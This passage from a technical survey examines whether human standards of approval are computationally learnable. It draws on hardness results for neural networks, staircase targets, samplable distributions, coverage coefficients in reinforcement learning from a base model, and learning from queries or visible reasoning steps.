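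A model can predict its data well on average without learning the hard part. Suppose a corpus contains a million yes-or-no facts, 10,000 of which are determined by a cipher with a secret key. A model that predicts the other 990,000 correctly with certainty, and gives each of the 10,000 a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.01 bits per fact. No efficient learner could do noticeably better, and the 10,000 facts look like noise to the developer. But a policy has to choose a reply, and if those facts determined which replies were acceptable, it would choose wrongly in about 5,000 of the 10,000 cases.

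The other reason is selection, since developers focus on tasks where training makes progress and publish those results. A long list of successes is therefore weaker evidence about a new task than it would be if someone had picked the tasks at random.

The successes are still some evidence for the optimistic view. People write a great deal about what they approve of and why, so predicting text well requires learning much of this. People also apply most of their standards within seconds and teach them to children by example, which would be surprising if the standards were as hard to learn that way as ciphers are. This evidence is stronger for everyday judgements than for unusual cases that people have written little about, which need separate evidence.

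### Well-behaved inputs are not enough

Many hardness proofs use artificial inputs, such as encrypted bits spread over large tables, so learning may be easy when the inputs are natural. Theorists have tested this idea on very well-behaved inputs, usually Gaussian ones, in which each number is drawn independently from a bell curve.

Gaussian inputs did not make the periodic targets that Shamir studied any easier for gradient methods. The simplest is cos(2π⟨w*, x⟩), where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs with hidden weights w*. The learner even knows that the target is a cosine and has to find only the weights. Unless the weights are very small, its expected squared error with weights w is approximately

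1 − exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

The error is therefore close to 1 almost everywhere. It is 0.7% below 1 at a distance of 0.5 from the right weights, and less than three parts in a billion below 1 at a distance of 1. In many dimensions, a random starting point is almost certain to be more than 1 away from the right weights.

His result for the reverse case, a simple fixed target with unrestricted inputs, uses a linear change of coordinates that turns almost any other target of the same form into the fixed one. If a learner unaffected by the choice of coordinates could learn the fixed target on every input distribution, it could also learn those other targets, including the ones believed to be hard.

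Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) assumed more benign conditions in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*. The inputs are independent and can follow any log-concave distribution, a family that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution on an interval. The target is a small network with one hidden layer, whose units can be smooth. It adds up a subset of the inputs, unknown to the learner, and applies a wave function to the total. This is a continuous analogue of parity, which is also a periodic function of a sum. If two candidate subsets differ in many inputs, those inputs shift the total across many periods of the wave, so one candidate's output gives almost no information about the other's.

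A statistical query learner needs a number of queries exponential in n, the number of inputs, to do noticeably better than a constant guess. The bound assumes that each answer is only about as accurate as an average over s²n examples, where s is the steepness of the units, so it does not cover learners that average over much larger batches. In experiments, Song and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent did no better than a constant guess once s√n passed a threshold.

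These two results cover particular kinds of learner. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, cover every efficient algorithm but assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. They ask whether hard networks are rare exceptions that become easy to learn after small random changes to their weights. In their setup, known as smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the network's weights, a small random number is added to each, and the learner only has to succeed on the altered network.

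The randomness does help when the network has one hidden layer and the inputs are Gaussian. Daniely and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm that learns such networks efficiently if the weights are non-degenerate (roughly, no unit's weights are close to a combination of the other units' weights). Small random changes to the weights almost always make them non-degenerate. Adding another layer of ReLU units makes learning hard again, even with Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights. Networks with one hidden layer are also hard to learn, even after random changes to their weights, if the inputs are mostly ones with a few zeros, plus a little Gaussian noise.

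The proof for the deeper networks encodes bits in normally distributed inputs. The network treats an input number as 0 if it falls below a cutoff that only one draw in n falls below, and as 1 otherwise. Some of the resulting bit strings encode a set of seed positions, and on those inputs the network's output depends on the matching bit of a pseudorandom generator. To make the network resistant to noise, Daniely and colleagues ensure that certain units receive a signal of at most −1 or at least 2. The noise moves the signal by at most one half, so it doesn't switch any of these units on or off by mistake.

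If each output bit of the generator in this construction depends on five seed bits, only about one input in 150 spells out a valid code. The network outputs 0 on all other inputs, so a learner that always answers 0 is right more than 99% of the time. This weakness matters for alignment. The theorem shows that a learner can't reach an error rate that shrinks as the problem grows, but a small fixed error rate may still be possible.

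Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rule out even a slight improvement on a constant guess when the inputs are Gaussian, the target has a single hidden layer, and the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. An earlier proof needed an adversary to choose the noise, so the hardness might have come from that choice. Li and colleagues rule this out by adding enough Gaussian noise to mask the adversary's.

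The hardness proof starts from a continuous version of learning with errors. Each example consists of a Gaussian input x and a label, which is the fractional part of γ⟨w, x⟩ plus a little noise, where w is a hidden direction. The factor γ must be at least 2√d, where d is the number of coordinates in x. With 1,000 coordinates that is about 63, so the label runs through its range 63 times when x moves one unit along w. An efficient learner for one-hidden-layer networks would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in any lattice. The structured lattices that Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacks are only a special case.

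This doesn't contradict the 2021 algorithm, because the weight vectors of the hard network's hidden units all point in the same direction w, which is about as degenerate as weights can be. Li and colleagues don't rule out that a fragile method based on lattice algebra might work if the noise is exponentially small, but real data is never that clean.

Therefore, neither well-behaved inputs nor a small network is enough by itself for efficient learning. In each of these cases, the target still changes rapidly or contains a hidden code.

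### Targets that reveal one variable at a time

The best-understood structure that makes a target learnable is a staircase. Suppose that d independent attributes describe each input, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that only three of them matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets:

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g(x) = x₁x₂x₃.

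The target g is a parity on three bits, and the learner doesn't know which three attributes they are. A learner that has found two of them predicts g no better than one that has found none.

For f, the average product with x₁ is 1, while it is 0 for every other single attribute. The first attribute therefore stands out. Once the learner has found it, it can look at

x₁ · f(x) = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃,

which uses the fact that x₁² = 1. Now x₂ stands out in the same way. Multiplying by x₂ as well gives x₂ + 1 + x₃, which reveals x₃. A network doesn't carry out these multiplications explicitly, but a hidden unit that already responds to x₁ receives a gradient that points towards x₂.

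As a rule of conduct, f could be "answer if the total is positive". A policy that uses only x₁ is right on six of the eight combinations of the three attributes, and the other two attributes determine the exceptions. Under g, the same policy is right on four of the eight, no better than chance.

Abbe and colleagues define a target written as a sum of such products as having the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new attribute. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property, even though its last term is a parity on four bits, because the earlier terms already include all four attributes. An exact combination of attributes is therefore no obstacle if each attribute also matters a little by itself.

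The property is provably necessary for a standard two-layer network, in the limit of very many units, to learn a fixed target from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient, except for unusual choices of the coefficients. A method that fits weights to a fixed list of features needs on the order of d³ examples for both f and g. The network needs fewer for f only because it can form new features as it trains.

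Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to targets with larger gaps. The leap of a target is the largest number of new attributes that any product introduces, when the products are in the most favourable order. So f has leap 1, g has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2. Their conjecture is that stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples takes about

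d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. With 1,000 attributes that is about a thousand steps for f and a million for g. A leap of 5 would take about 10^12.

The exponent comes from the size of the gradient at the start of training. For a product of k attributes, the gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2) on a relevant attribute and d^(−(k+1)/2) on an irrelevant one. With g and 1,000 attributes, these are a thousandth and a millionth, so the relevant attributes emerge only after updates accumulate over many steps. With f, the gradient on x₁ is of order 1 from the start.

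Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on d = 100 attributes. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 attributes. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly each time the network learned the next group of attributes. The first term took roughly d steps, the next two about d³ each, and the last, which introduces five new attributes at once, about d⁴. That last term is a parity on 14 bits, which by itself would have a leap of 14.

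The conjecture has been proved only for a representative family of targets with Gaussian inputs, on a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with some technical modifications. Abbe and colleagues also give a matching lower bound for methods that use only correlations with the label. Reusing examples may reduce the number needed, and they conjecture an exponent of about half the leap in that case.

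These results rest on two assumptions that separate them from language models. The first is that the number of relevant attributes is fixed or grows very slowly, while a human standard may depend on thousands. The second is that the attributes are independent and evenly balanced, which real ones seldom are. Imbalance can make the relevant attributes easier to find. If each attribute equals +1 with probability 75%, the covariance of x₁ with x₁x₂x₃ is 3/16 instead of 0, so a learner can detect the relevant attributes even when the standard is only their product. But the covariance shrinks quickly as the product includes more attributes, and with 50 it is about 10^−15, which no feasible training run could detect.

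### Restricting where the data comes from

Optimists can also appeal to the very mild assumption that real data comes from a distribution that can be sampled efficiently. PAC learning requires success on every input distribution, including those that no fast program can sample from. Prompts come from people and software, so such distributions should never arise. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study learners that only have to succeed on samplable distributions, meaning those that a polynomial-size circuit can generate from random bits.

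Some class of yes-or-no functions provably needs exponentially many examples in standard PAC learning, but only polynomially many examples and polynomial time if the distribution is samplable. The proof relies on no unproven assumption. It uses an evasive set, which is a huge set of inputs from which a small circuit can produce only a few memorised members. The functions in the class may take any values on the evasive set and equal 0 everywhere else. With 200-bit inputs, the set can have 2^100 members, and the VC dimension can then be 2^100 too. But samples from a samplable distribution either rarely fall in the set or keep falling on the same few members, so the learner can memorise the labels it has seen and answer 0 for every other input.

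Most functions in that class have no short description, so the theorem isn't about compact policies. For functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues prove a separation in running time, assuming that one-way functions exist and that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. The second assumption would itself imply P ≠ NP. They also show that both assumptions hold relative to a random oracle, an idealised model where every program can consult the same random function. The class they use consists of pseudorandom functions that are switched off outside the evasive set. Learning this class takes more than polynomial time in the standard model but only polynomial time in the samplable one.

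Real training data would avoid some hard cases, but not the ones that matter most for alignment. The standard built from a cipher remains hard to learn on uniformly random prompts, which anyone can generate by tossing coins. The proofs from public-key encryption also need samplable examples, because the attacker has to make the training data. The theorem that Guerzhoy criticises already assumes a samplable distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that this condition doesn't exclude even sources that mostly produce ungrammatical strings.

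The benefit can also disappear when the inputs become more complex. For any circuit size s, some class needs only polynomially many examples when a circuit of size s generates the inputs, but exponentially many when the circuit is larger by a factor of about n log s. A developer who relied on simple training prompts could lose the guarantee if later users wrote slightly more complicated ones. Blanc and colleagues describe samplability as a baseline property of real distributions, and call for a better understanding of what else those distributions have in common.

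### Models that treat hard structure as chance

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, offers an explanation of how models can succeed in a world that contains hard structure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so we can calculate the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Fortnow calls such a distribution computable, which is a stronger property than being samplable. For example, a program can easily pick a random x and print f(x) followed by x. But if f is a one-way function, no efficient program can calculate the probability of each continuation after seeing f(x), because that would require inverting f.

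The world produces samplable data, and a model has to approximate it with a computable distribution. Fortnow's main theorem is that when the data comes from a pseudorandom generator, any efficient model that fits it at least as well as the uniform distribution must itself be almost exactly uniform. Otherwise, the model's probabilities would provide a fast test for telling the generator's output from random bits. If the generator stretches a 128-bit key into 1,000 bits, the output contains 872 bits of regularity, and an efficient model captures practically none of it. In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to treating a coin toss as random because the physics is too complicated to work out.

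The theorem describes the best model that exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Fortnow gives an example of a model that exists but can't be learned efficiently. The training data consists of pairs, each with an encrypted message followed by the original message, all encrypted under one key. A model with the key stored in its weights can decrypt the first half of each pair and predict the second perfectly. No efficient training process could find those weights from the pairs, because that would break the cipher.

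On Fortnow's account, language models can succeed even if some of what they model is hard, so good prediction is weaker evidence that the targets are easy. When a reward model gives two replies equal scores, people may really be divided over them, or they may consistently draw a distinction that the model failed to learn.

### Measuring the structure of human approval

The optimistic view now rests on the testable premise that human approval is closer to a staircase than to a bare parity. Nobody has yet measured this. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a measurement on the outputs of trained models.

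They hide different subsets of the words in a text, or of the patches in an image, and record how the model's output changes. They then write the output as a weighted sum of products, like f above, and keep the products with the largest weights. They remove one feature at a time from each of these products and check whether the smaller product is also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average share of smaller products that are on the list. It was consistently above 80% on 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

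Even the target 1 + x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network can learn one attribute at a time, scores only 71% on this test, because it lacks products such as x₂x₃. A rate above 80% therefore suggests that a network could learn the attributes in more than one order. But the result can't settle anything about people, because gradient descent produced those models. We would expect their outputs to have a structure that gradient descent can learn, whatever the structure of the standard behind the training data.

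Researchers could apply the same method to people by switching meaningful features of a reply on and off, such as a warning, a source, an admission of doubt or a factual error. Hiding random words would turn the reply into nonsense. Butler and colleagues use up to 8·n·log₂ n variants for n features, so 30 features would require up to about 1,200 versions of a reply, or 12,000 judgements per prompt if each version were judged ten times. The most useful number to report would be the leap, since it bears directly on training time. The prompts would have to include unusual and contested requests, because the optimistic view is already most plausible for everyday ones.

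To save on queries, Butler and colleagues fit decision trees to the outputs, but these are good at finding staircases and poor at finding other structure. A researcher who used only trees would need a check for what they missed, and repeated judgements provide one by showing how far people agree with one another. If people agreed on 95% of the variants and the fitted rule predicted 94% of their verdicts, there would be little room for hidden structure. If the rule predicted only 75%, the 20-point gap could come from a feature that the researcher forgot to vary, or from a combination of features whose effect can't be detected from any smaller part of it.

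## Whether a pretrained model makes the search feasible

Most of the hardness results so far concern a learner that starts without a pretrained model. But developers start alignment training from a base model that already writes fluent text and gives some good replies to many prompts. The learner then only has to find those replies and make them more likely. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi work out when starting from such a model makes the search feasible.

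### Ratings and samples

The learner can call two oracles, and calls to each are counted separately. A reward oracle takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score between 0 and R_max. It represents a human rater or an automatic checker, and its scores can be noisy. A sampling oracle takes a prompt and returns a reply drawn from the base model. Ratings are often expensive, while sampling takes only computing time. Because drawing each sample takes time, a lower bound on the number of samples is also a lower bound on running time. This bound doesn't require a cryptographic assumption.

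Let π_ref be the base model and r(x, y) the average score of reply y. The learner tries to maximise

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the replies that π gives. It is zero if π is the same as the base model and grows as π drifts away, so β sets the price of drifting. The policy with the highest J_β is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

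where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Foster and colleagues also assume that the score is a weighted sum ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ of d features of the prompt and reply, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting other weights θ into the formula for π* gives other policies π_θ, called linear softmax policies. They resemble language models in which training changes only the last layer. This assumption helps the learner a lot, because the features already contain everything the score depends on and the learner has to find only the d weights.

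### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the target policy and the base model:

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and replies y.

The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of replies a learner has to draw from the base model before one resembles the target policy's. It never exceeds exp(R_max/β), because the penalty keeps the target policy from moving further from the base model.

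Small differences per token can make C enormous. Suppose each token of some reply is 1.1 times as likely under the target as under the base model, for example 55% instead of 50%. Over 200 tokens, the ratio is 1.1^200, or about 1.9 × 10^8. A learner that waited for such a reply by chance would have to generate about 38 billion tokens.

However, people usually accept many different replies to a prompt. Suppose that acceptable replies score 1, all others score 0, and the base model gives an acceptable reply with probability γ. The target then raises the probability of every acceptable reply by the same factor. Their total probability can't exceed 1, so C is at most 1/γ. If γ = 0.2, as in the example for the tournament of Hanneke and colleagues, C is at most 5 however long the replies are. For C to be 1.9 × 10^8, acceptable replies in every possible wording would together have to make up at most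 one in 190 million of the base model's replies to some prompt.

The penalty also affects C. Suppose γ is one in a million. With β = 0.05, the target gives an acceptable reply 99.8% of the time, and C is about a million. With β = 0.1, C falls to about 22,000, but the target gives an acceptable reply only 2.2% of the time. A stronger penalty makes the search easier by lowering the target's rate of acceptable replies, so a policy that is optimal for J_β can be far from aligned.

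### Why the learner can't avoid sampling

Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner needs a number of samples of order at least

min( C, exp(R_max/β) ),

unless it has a constant fraction of all possible replies rated. This is the simplified form of the bound. With R_max = 1, the full proof gives exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β), and it needs at least 1/β³ features. For β = 0.05, that means 8,000 features and a bound of order 22,000 instead of 485 million. The bound still grows exponentially as β shrinks.

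The proof uses a single prompt with one good reply among a huge number of others. The base model almost always gives the same useless reply and very rarely gives the good one. The features of the good reply are the correct weights θ*. Every other reply has features of zero, so nothing can be learned about θ* from it.

There are too many possible replies for the learner to find the good one by guessing and having each guess rated. It can instead sample from the base model until the good reply appears, which takes about C draws, or sample from another policy π_θ, which might make the good reply more likely. Switching from the base model to π_θ multiplies the odds of the good reply by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), which is less than e ≈ 2.7 unless ⟨θ, θ*⟩ is at least β. In d dimensions, at most a fraction exp(−β²d/2) of directions meet this condition, so a random choice of θ almost never raises the odds by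 a factor of e or more.

The theorem covers learners that receive sampled replies and their features, but not the exact probabilities the model assigns. In this example, the probability of the useless reply under π_θ depends on ⟨θ, θ*⟩, so a learner could calculate θ* from about d exact values. Developers can read such probabilities from their own models, so the theorem doesn't settle what a learner with full access to the network could do. Foster and colleagues expect similar lower bounds to be harder to prove for learners that use these probabilities.

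### Few ratings, many samples

The number of ratings doesn't have to grow with C, because only d weights are unknown. Ratings of a modest number of varied replies can determine those weights, even if none of the replies is good.

Online DPO, a common training method, collects ratings on pairs of replies from the current policy and uses them to update it. It finds unusual replies only by chance, and in the worst case it needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R_max/β)) ratings. XPO (Xie et al., 2024) adds a bonus that encourages the policy to explore. It needs on the order of d²/ε² ratings to get within ε of the best J_β, regardless of C. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the bonus makes the training objective non-convex, and nobody knows how to optimise it in polynomial time.

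Foster and colleagues give an algorithm called SpannerSampling that needs few ratings and also runs efficiently when C is small:

1. Draw many pairs of replies from the base model. Request ratings for a pair only if its two replies differ in a direction of feature space that earlier pairs have not covered well.
2. Estimate the weights from all the ratings so far, by least squares.
3. Draw more replies from the base model and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(estimated score/β). Ignore the estimate for replies that differ in directions step 1 did not cover.
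4. Have a kept reply rated along with a fresh one from the base model, add both ratings to the data, and go back to step 2.

Step 1 can go through a very large number of samples while using few ratings, because a d-dimensional space allows only a limited number of new directions. With R_max = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs d²/(β · min(ε, β)) ratings. The number of samples is C/β² times the square of the number of ratings. The lower bound shows that a learner of this kind can't avoid this growth in proportion to C.

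The upper and lower bounds agree only up to polynomial factors, which can be very large. With d = 100, β = ε = 0.05 and C = 1.9 × 10^8, the formulas give 4 million ratings and about 10^24 samples. The finished policy also takes a lot of compute to run, because it filters the base model's output. Each reply can take about C samples, or 38 billion tokens in the 200-token example. At C = 5, the extra compute would hardly matter.

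### Why the learner has to filter before asking for ratings

SpannerSampling chooses which of its samples to have rated. Many other methods don't choose, and every reply they send for rating is a fresh draw from some π_θ. Foster and colleagues call this second approach proper exploration, which includes Online DPO, XPO and any other method that explores by training a new policy in the class. Unlike proper learning, proper exploration allows the final policy to lie outside the class.

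They prove that no proper explorer can use only a polynomial number of ratings and also run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which extends the ordinary hypothesis to algorithms that use randomness.

The proof starts from Max-k-DNF, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible from a long list. Each clause requires k particular yes-or-no variables to take particular values. In the proof, each clause becomes a reply, and there is one extra null reply that the base model gives almost every time. The weights θ represent an assignment of values to the variables. A policy π_θ gives a clause's reply a noticeable probability only if the assignment meets all k requirements. If one fails, the reply's odds fall by a factor of at least exp(1/(kβ)), which is about 22,000 for k = 10 and β = 0.01.

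A proper explorer therefore gets ratings only for the null reply, from which it learns nothing, until its weights satisfy many clauses. Someone who wants to solve the puzzle can run the explorer and answer every rating request with zero, the correct rating for the null reply. If the explorer starts to produce other replies, its weights already encode a good assignment. SpannerSampling avoids the problem by drawing about exp(1/β) samples from the base model and requesting ratings only for the informative ones.

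This theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. October's refutations of the ordinary hypothesis also refute the randomised version, because a randomised algorithm can ignore its coin tosses. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed a month later. As stated, the theorem therefore no longer rules anything out.

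Its conclusion probably still holds. The proof would turn an efficient proper explorer into an algorithm that approximates Max-k-DNF in time about 2^O(log³ d), far faster than any algorithm the refutations provide. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^c). That should be enough if translating 3SAT into Max-k-DNF makes the problem only polynomially larger, but this repair still needs a proof.

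### One token at a time

The ratio of 1.9 × 10^8 comes from multiplying 200 factors of 1.1. A learner that could find the right tokens one by one would face each factor separately instead of their product. Similarly, a safe with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 trials.

Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's probability for a single next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This coefficient can be as low as 2 when the coefficient for whole replies is 2^200, or about 10^60.

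Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling works from the last token to the first, so when it evaluates an early token, it has already learned how to continue from there. The number of samples is polynomial in the token-level coefficient, and the number of ratings is polynomial in the length of the reply and the number of features. Raters still score only complete replies. The polynomials are much larger than for the original algorithm, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

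The algorithm needs two further assumptions. The first is that the learner can restart generation from any partial reply, which is easy with a language model. The second, which is much stronger, is that at every position a weighted sum of known features describes how the target changes the probabilities of the next token. This can fail even when the score of a complete reply is such a sum, because the value of a partial reply also depends on all the ways the base model might continue it. Without the second assumption, an early token may give no usable sign of whether it leads to a good reply.

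### Short programs and hard searches

Good coverage is not enough to make learning feasible. When the standard uses a cipher to decide between replies A and B, a base model that picks at random is right half the time, so C is below 2, yet no efficient learner can predict the right reply to a new prompt. SpannerSampling doesn't help because it needs features whose weighted sum gives the score, and no short list of quickly computable features can do that for a cipher without using the key. A base model therefore has to supply suitable features as well as good replies.

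Adapting real models takes little information, which is one sign that they supply a good deal of both. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly brings them out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested this with their measure of program length on three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation (FLORES-200) and following instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

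Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. Instruction following, the closest of the three tasks to alignment, took slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach its best level. The programs contain compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights, and their length excludes standard software libraries. Shorter programs may exist, so these lengths are upper limits.

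The last few points of performance can require a far longer program. The SmolLM3 base model's mathematics score kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model. For models that had already been through ordinary post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. So post-training had made good performance much easier to reach, although for these two models it had included training data for both the mathematics and instruction-following tasks.

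In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even shorter adaptation. They used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on the same mathematics test. When they trained on worked examples instead, the model needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do equally well. The length of the shortest known program therefore depends partly on the training method used to find it.

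These 26 bytes have about 4 × 10^62 possible settings, so training can't have found a good one by trying them all. Presumably small changes to the 13 numbers made correct solutions slightly more or less common, which gave the optimiser a direction to move in. A 128-bit cipher key is 10 bytes shorter, but no known training method can find it, because a key with a single wrong bit predicts no better than a random key. By the counting bound, a feasible number of clean examples would identify either the 13 numbers or the key, so description length doesn't show which of them training can find.

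### Unfamiliar situations with high stakes

Base models almost certainly assign a reasonable probability to acceptable replies to everyday requests. Researchers disagree about whether this also holds in situations that are rare or absent in the training text and where a mistake would be very harmful, such as when an AI agent has to decide whether to shut down part of a power grid.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for optimism. They measure coverage by how often a reply from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution, rather than by the single worst ratio. If this is rare, drawing about N replies and picking the best works well. They prove that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, even for long replies, where the model's total prediction error can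 be large. But they assume that the pretraining data contains good replies to the task, and see little hope of good coverage otherwise.

Chen and colleagues' measure of coverage is also an average, so it can hide a rare failure. A simple case that they analyse shows how. Suppose that a certain reply occurs once in 10,000 examples and that the model learns from only 1,000. There is a 90% chance that the reply is missing from those 1,000, in which case the model that fits them best gives it a probability of zero. Coverage then fails only 0.01% of the time by their measure, but no amount of sampling will produce the reply, even if it is the right response to an emergency. A real network generalises from similar text, so it would rarely assign exactly zero, but how far it generalises to new situations is in dispute.

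Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate the effect of such gaps in coverage. In their model, each prompt has exactly one correct reply, which scores 1, and all others score 0. Rating a wrong reply therefore rules out only that reply, so poor coverage can increase the number of ratings needed as well as the number of samples.

Suppose the base model gives the correct reply with probability at least 1% on 95% of prompts, but does no better than random tokens on the other 5%. Reducing the error rate to 6% takes on the order of a hundred ratings, multiplied by a factor that depends on how clearly the correct tokens stand out. Reducing it to 4% may take any learner about 2^200 ratings in the worst case, even with only two options per token in a 200-token reply.

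More pretraining examples of the same task don't necessarily make the search gradually easier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case, the base model does no better than chance on the hardest prompts until it has seen almost enough examples to solve the task without further training. Their analysis leaves out what a network might learn from text about other tasks, which is what optimists rely on.

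Developers can also change what the base model covers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after post-training. If these scores are rates of bad behaviour, the models behaved acceptably more than half the time before the change, so on average coverage was not the obstacle on those tests. The experiment is evidence that pretraining text can raise the probability of good behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can do so when that probability starts near zero.

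The best argument for optimism may be that the right action in an unfamiliar situation is often simple. An assistant can stop, explain what it is unsure about and ask a person. Such a reply might take 20 tokens, and a ratio of 1.1 per token would compound to only 6.7 over the whole reply. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people asking for help.

This works only if stopping is acceptable, which it may not be for a system landing an aircraft. The model also has to recognise that the situation calls for caution, which depends on its features, not on how likely it is to produce the cautious reply. If the right response is an original plan of 2,000 tokens, the same factor of 1.1 per token gives a ratio of about 6 × 10^82. Many equally good plans would lower the coefficient, but nobody knows how many exist.

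## Whether more detailed feedback removes the hardness

A base model shortens the search by making good replies more likely. A teacher can also shorten it by giving more detailed feedback than a verdict on each reply. Most of the hardness results so far assume that the learner gets random prompts with the correct final answers. Some of these results no longer hold if the learner can ask its own questions or see the steps that lead to each answer.

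### Learning by asking questions

A finite automaton reads a sequence of events one at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result for automata applies to learning from random examples. Angluin's method avoids this hardness by using a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a sequence on which it is wrong.

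Suppose an assistant may make a payment only if the customer has confirmed it twice since last changing it. The learner first asks whether to pay after an empty history, a single confirmation and a single change, and the teacher answers "no" each time. The learner then proposes never to pay, and the teacher replies that payment is right after two confirmations. Adding a confirmation therefore makes payment acceptable if the customer has already confirmed once, but not if the history is empty, so these two histories must belong to different states. By comparing histories in this way, the learner finds three states (no confirmations since the last change, one, and two or more) and works out how each event changes the state. It needs ten membership queries and two proposals.

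For an automaton with s states, s proposals are enough, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. The number of membership queries is polynomial in s, the number of event types and the length of the longest counterexample. No person could confirm that a complete policy is right everywhere, so the learner can test each proposal on random labelled examples. With 100 states and ε = δ = 0.01, that takes 921 examples per proposal, or about 92,000 for 100 proposals.

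However, asking questions doesn't help a learner with pseudorandom functions. The learner may also ask about histories that never occur in practice, and people have no settled view on those.

### Showing the steps

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly applying the same network to the text so far. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this process. A rule reads a string of bits and adds one bit to the end. After T repetitions, the last bit is the answer, and the new bits before it are the chain of thought. In the paper's main example, the rule is a linear threshold. It gives each of the last d bits a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that equal 1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a cutoff.

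If the learner sees only prompts and final answers, no polynomial-time algorithm, even an improper one, can get the error below one half by any fixed amount. This result assumes that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, which follows from the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant, and also from the local-generator assumption and one about lattices. The proof shows that a repeated threshold can imitate any such circuit.

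If the learner also sees the steps, the problem becomes easy. Suppose d = 3, the string ends in 101 and the next bit is 1. Then the weights for the first and third positions must add up to at least the cutoff. If another string ends in 011 and the next bit is 0, the weights for the second and third positions must add up to less than the cutoff. A thousand examples with 100 steps each give 100,000 inequalities, and linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that satisfy them all.

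Visible steps make much less difference to the amount of data needed than to the computation. Ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy, d² examples are enough with final answers alone and d·log T with visible steps, but Joshi and colleagues don't know whether learning from final answers alone actually requires more examples. Final answers are therefore enough to identify a good rule, and the steps mainly make it computationally feasible to find.

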